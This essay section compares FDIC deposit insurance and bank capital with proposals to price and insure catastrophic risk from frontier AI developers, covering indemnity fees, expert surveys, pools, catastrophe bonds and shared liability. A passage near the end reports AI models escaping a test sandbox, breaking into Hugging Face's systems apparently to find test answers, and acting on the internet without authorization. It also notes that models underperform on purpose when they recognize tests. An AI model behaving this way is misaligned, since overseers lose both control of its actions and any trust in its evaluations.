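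Capital rules take effect before a crisis. In the option example, raising a bank's capital from $40 million to $80 million cut the cost of insuring it from 63 basis points to 14. The extra capital absorbs losses whether the bank fails alone or with hundreds of others. The regulator doesn't need to know whether a bad year comes once in 50 years or once in 200, so capital is a more dependable protection than a premium based on such an estimate. But a capital rule can have the same gap as the premium. If it requires equal capital for two loans that are equally likely to default, but one defaults mainly in recessions and pays more interest for that reason, banks will still prefer that loan.

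## Proposals to charge AI developers for risk, and how far banking resembles their case

A bank's capital protects its insurer only up to the amount the owners have at stake. Similarly, a disaster caused by an AI system could cost more than its developer is worth. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay what it owes for the harm it causes. Such a company has too little reason to guard against very large losses, since a $1 trillion disaster would cost its owners no more than one just big enough to bankrupt it. Several writers want to correct this by charging developers for the risk in advance.

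### A compulsory indemnity with a price

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover developers' liability for disasters too big for private insurers and charge each developer a fee based on risk. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of "effective compute" (the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the software) would have to take part and pay for each training run.

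A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. It would survey experts, including the developers, every year or so to estimate the probabilities. A developer that had skipped the latest survey would not be allowed to train a new frontier model. Trout reasons that developers know more about their systems than a government inspector could easily find out, and that a survey would let them report the risk without handing over sensitive details.

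Developers would save money by understating the risk, so Trout would pay respondents according to a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. Answers that turn out more common than people predicted earn more. Suppose respondents predict that 20 percent of them will put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, and 30 percent do. They also predict that 50 percent will choose 1 in 10,000, and only 40 percent do. The scores are:

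1 in 1,000: ln(30% ÷ 20%) = 0.41

1 in 10,000: ln(40% ÷ 50%) = −0.22

People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do. In theory, each respondent therefore expects an honest answer to score best, as long as they expect most of the others to be honest too.

The reward for answering honestly also has to exceed what a developer could save on its fee by understating the risk. If a $200 million fee depends on the average answer of 100 people who all see the same risk, a developer among them could save $2 million by answering zero. Trout suggests making the rewards much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Most respondents would be independent experts anyway. But even if the method works perfectly, it only gets people to report what they believe, so the result will be an average of guesses if nobody knows how likely a disaster is.

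The fee could also give developers little reason to take more care. Trout criticizes the fee that the US government charged nuclear plants for indemnity, which depended only on their maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully. Yet Trout recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, and the sample survey question is about how likely a model trained with a given amount of it is to cause a disaster. If the fee depended on nothing else, a developer could lower it by training a smaller model, but not by training the same model more safely. For the fee to reward care, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards.

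Trout would spend the fees on public programs, including safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many backers. Under the usual formula, called quadratic financing, a project that received $1 million from each of five developers would end up with $25 million, while a project that received $5 million from one developer would get nothing extra. Because the fees would already be spent, the Treasury would have to find the money to pay victims after a disaster.

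### Pools, bonds and federal backstops

Other proposals leave more of the risk with private companies. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance would cover only extreme ones. Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, models a government-backed scheme on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that limits and spreads the cost of nuclear accidents. Henson is as concerned with compensating people harmed by medical AI or self-driving vehicles as with preventing a catastrophe.

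*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favors requiring AI developers to buy insurance from a single specialized insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Under this proposal, a developer could not use its own subsidiary as the insurer, because a subsidiary would be a weak check on its parent.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also expect the largest losses to require a government backstop. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS, gives figures for such an arrangement. Private companies would bear roughly the first $500 million of losses, and an industry-funded pool would cover losses up to the low tens of billions. If the pool held $30 billion, the government would still pay about 97 percent of a $1 trillion loss. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop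 but warns against setting its terms before anyone has collected data on losses.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes covering AI disasters with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happened, some or all of the investors' money would go toward the damage, and they would lose that amount. The developer's payments would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices.

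Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent of the investors' money each year. Because the risk is new and hard to model, they expect investors to want a further four to six times that amount:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

Developers would therefore pay five to seven times the expected loss, while the banks in the example of 100 banks paid double. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to ten times that size within years, which would still be at most 0.5% of $1 trillion.

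### Where the FDIC comes in

Most of these proposals take their precedents from outside banking. Trout's indemnity proposal draws on nuclear and terrorism insurance, and its closest link to banking is a brief reference to companies that are "too big to fail". Stetler's list of precedents adds crop, flood and medical malpractice insurance.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses the FDIC as a model only for deciding how developers would split unpaid damages. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, its rivals would have to pay the rest. A risk formula, which Friedman compares to the FDIC's, would set each rival's share. Suppose the damage came to $300 billion and the developer responsible could pay $100 billion. A rival with 30 percent of the surviving developers' total risk score would owe $60 billion of the remaining $200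 billion.

Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) and revenue from AI products. Because all three mainly measure size, the formula so far has something like the FDIC's premium base but no real equivalent of its risk-based rate, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size.

Friedman's stronger argument is that developers would watch one another, as Indiana's banks did when they guaranteed one another's debts. A handful of AI developers could do this more easily than 9,000 scattered banks. They could share safety tools and agree on audits, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law. But the plan depends on rivals being able to pay after a disaster. Reti and Weil expect a large AI disaster to lower the value of AI companies generally, which might leave several of them unable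 to do so.

Two other proposals borrow from other parts of financial regulation instead of deposit insurance, and neither includes an insurance fund. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the Basel III rules on bank capital, so that developers would need stronger safeguards as their systems became more powerful, autonomous or widely connected. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body that would test advanced models and be based on Finra, which regulates US brokerage firms (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, July 2026).

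### A fund that would take 1,000 years to fill

Suppose AI developers together have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The amount is only an illustration, but it lies between two disasters that Friedman cites for scale: Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The expected loss is:

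0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

If developers paid exactly that, and the fund earned no interest, it would take 1,000 years to collect enough to cover one disaster, and there is a 63 percent chance that a disaster would happen before then. If the fund earned 2 percent a year above inflation, it would take about 154 years to fill. At that rate, it would hold about $11 billion after ten years, or roughly 1 percent of the loss.

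The fund would also have to last through long periods without a claim, since there is a 90 percent chance that a century would pass without such a disaster. Most banks stopped paying premiums within a year of their deposit insurance fund reaching its target in 1995.

In practice, the government would pay for almost all of a disaster on this scale. The fee would be useful mainly for giving developers a reason to make the disaster less likely. Trout accepts this and says the scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which makes a company pay for harm it would otherwise impose on others. If the disaster killed everyone, there would be no one to compensate, so the fee could only work as a deterrent.

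A fee meant to deter risk has to be accurate in a different way from one meant to raise money. Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of causing the $1 trillion loss, so each should pay $200 million a year. One of them could halve its risk with a safeguard that costs $60 million a year. The safeguard is worth buying because it cuts the expected loss by $100 million a year. The table shows whether the fee would persuade the developer to buy it.

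| How the insurer sets the fee | Fee without the safeguard | Fee with it | Saving | Worth buying for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate of risk | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Estimate ten times too low | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| Estimate ten times too high | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Yes, even at $900 million |
| Right on average, but based only on computing power | $200 million | $200 million | $0 | No |

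The last fee would raise the right amount of money but do nothing to encourage the safeguard. The FDIC's old flat rate had the same fault. It was high enough to cover sixty years of losses in the agency's own simulation, but it gave banks no reason to be careful.

An insurer that could only rank safeguards correctly could still steer developers toward the better of two safeguards that cost the same. To get developers to spend the right amount, it would also need to know roughly how likely a disaster was, and experts disagree widely about that likelihood. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median expert put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25 percent or more. A fee based on the higher estimates would be at least five times as high as one based on the median.

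A fee based on computing power would still have some effect. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity because they rise with how much a company does. Developers might train fewer very large models, or wait until they could show that a model was safe. That would help if size were the main source of danger, but under a fee on size alone, the most careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a model of the same size. Banking offers limited reassurance, because there is good evidence that premiums changed how banks raised money but only weak evidence that they made banks take less risk.

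### How the two industries compare

| | Banks insured by the FDIC | Developers of the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Thousands | About five |
| Past failures | More than 2,900 from 1980 to 1994, and 489 from 2008 to 2013 | No catastrophe, but hundreds of smaller incidents a year |
| Access for examiners | Supervisors can inspect every bank | Mostly voluntary in the United States |
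| Warning signs | Falling capital, bad loans, worse ratings | Test results and near misses |
| Who is harmed | Mainly depositors, up to a known sum | Potentially anyone, with no clear limit |
| Shared causes of loss | House prices, interest rates, regional recessions | Flaws in widely used models, and attacks that work on several |
| Political weight of the payers | Many firms with strong trade associations | A few firms on which other companies and governments depend |

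The small number of developers makes them easier to supervise but much harder to price. Over ten years, five developers would give an insurer 50 years of experience between them. If none caused a catastrophe, that record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 6 percent for each developer:

(1 − 6%)⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

That is 300 times the 1 in 5,000 chance in the example. When the FDIC insured about 9,000 institutions, it gained about 9,000 institution-years of experience every year.

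A bank examiner can demand a bank's loan files, but Mehta notes that neither of the two US federal agencies best placed to collect reports of AI incidents can compel developers to provide them. Illinois, however, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and both Illinois and New York require outside audits. But CSIS points out that neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence, so developers may choose their own auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for relying on insurers instead, because an insurer loses money if it judges a risk wrongly. But the government would bear most of the loss from the largest disasters.

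Tests of AI models have produced warning signs. In July 2026, OpenAI said that models had escaped a sealed environment while it was testing their hacking ability with safeguards switched off. They had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find the test answers. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live internet without authorization in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. CSIS, which describes both cases, says that none of the summer's escapes did substantial harm.

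An insurer could reasonably charge more after incidents like these, much as the FDIC does when examiners lower a bank's rating. But the FDIC knows how often banks with a poor rating have failed, while no one knows how many escapes to expect for every disaster. Tests can also mislead. Mehta cites evidence that advanced models sometimes perform worse on purpose when they recognize a test. Bankers may hide problems from examiners too, but being examined doesn't change the loans themselves.

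Who gets the money matters for moral hazard. Deposit insurance does nothing for a failed bank's owners, but an indemnity would pay a developer's victims on the developer's behalf, so the developer could survive a disaster it had caused. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation for AI could make the public bear the losses while companies keep the profits. As a remedy, Friedman considers making the developer pay until it has nothing left before anyone else contributes, which would put it in much the same position as a failed bank. Friedman hesitates because bankrupting a developer might also end important safety work or hand its technology to someone less careful.

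Losses from AI could be even more closely linked than bank failures. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues. A flaw in one model could therefore harm thousands of unrelated businesses on the same day. Mehta adds that a way around one developer's safeguards may also work on its rivals'. Insuring more of the businesses that use these models would not spread such a risk, just as insuring more banks doesn't protect the FDIC from a fall in house prices.

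Developers may also find it easier than banks to get their fees lowered. In 1995 thousands of banks had to agree on what they wanted, usually through their associations, and large and small banks often disagreed. Five developers could coordinate more easily. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, describes how OpenAI's deals with other companies and foreign governments give those partners a stake in its survival, so they may lobby for it. But the public might notice a fee cut for five famous companies more readily than one for the banking industry.

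### What insurers can measure and will cover

Private insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting their exposure. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to a press report that CSIS cites. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were still spreading through general and professional liability policies.

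Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but usually for no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case. A thousand policies as large as OpenAI's would cover less than a third of a $1 trillion loss.

Insurers' caution is understandable. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. The problems included the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' inability to see how their customers use AI. Claims have ranged from one for C$812, over false information an airline's chatbot gave a customer, to the copyright settlement. The problem is worse for the most advanced models, because developers restrict access to some of them.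 The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

People who want insurance to play a bigger role admit that much of what it would need is missing. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that there is still no sophisticated way to model the risks of the most advanced systems. They have a commercial interest in pointing out this gap, because Dattani and Kvist founded a company that is developing such models and Trout works there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposed rules for advanced AI, finds that most of the necessary measurement methods and assessors do not exist yet.

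Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow, as one did for cyberattacks. This is plausible for ordinary claims, which are frequent enough to provide data, but much less so for a loss that has never happened.

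Insurers could estimate the cost of such a loss without waiting for one. Each year, the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack to insurers and requires most of them to calculate what it would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes the same exercise for AI. The whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Because the exercise assumes that the attack has happened, it could help an AI insurer estimate how much it would lose in a disaster, but not how likely the disaster is. That probability is the most uncertain part of the expected loss, and insurers would have to estimate it some other way.

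### How far the banking record can guide an AI insurer

The FDIC sorted banks by risk long before it could quantify that risk reliably. Its nine classes of 1993 were crude, but banks in the worst class failed about 37 times as often as banks in the best. Later formulas gave earlier warning as the agency gathered more data. An AI insurer could also start with a few broad classes, based on developers' security, safeguards and test results, and refine them as incidents accumulated.

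An AI insurer would have one advantage over an insurer of banks or nuclear plants, which is that testers can attack a working AI system repeatedly at little cost (Trout, 2026). Trout also notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s had very little data, yet they put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran. That proved roughly right, while a government report had put it at 1 in 20,000. Experts can disagree badly, but the insurers' accuracy suggests that people with money at stake can sometimes make useful estimates from little evidence.

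The banking record is hard to apply to AI because the FDIC learned from failures. It knows that its risk classes ranked banks correctly because hundreds of banks in them later failed, and it built its 2016 formula from failures that had cost the fund tens of billions of dollars. Without a disaster, an AI insurer could keep giving its best rating to the most dangerous developer for decades. Smaller incidents would reveal the mistake only if they had the same causes as large ones. An escape from a test environment might, but a chatbot's false promise of a refund is probably little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

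The FDIC was also able to make up for premiums that proved too low, because it paid depositors anyway and recovered the money from the surviving banks over several years. The same approach could work for an AI disaster that cost $10 billion, about as much as the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. Five developers splitting that cost equally over eight years would each pay $250 million a year. For a $1 trillion disaster, each would owe $25 billion a year, assuming that all five were still in business. And if a disaster killed many people, later payments could not make up for the deaths.

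The banking record is therefore a better guide to pricing smaller AI disasters than the largest ones. An insurer could use it to set fees for losses in the billions, and would gradually learn from claims and near misses which developers it had misjudged. For losses in the trillions, a fee might still discourage some risks, but it might not be high enough, so the government would need other ways to stop a developer from doing something too dangerous.
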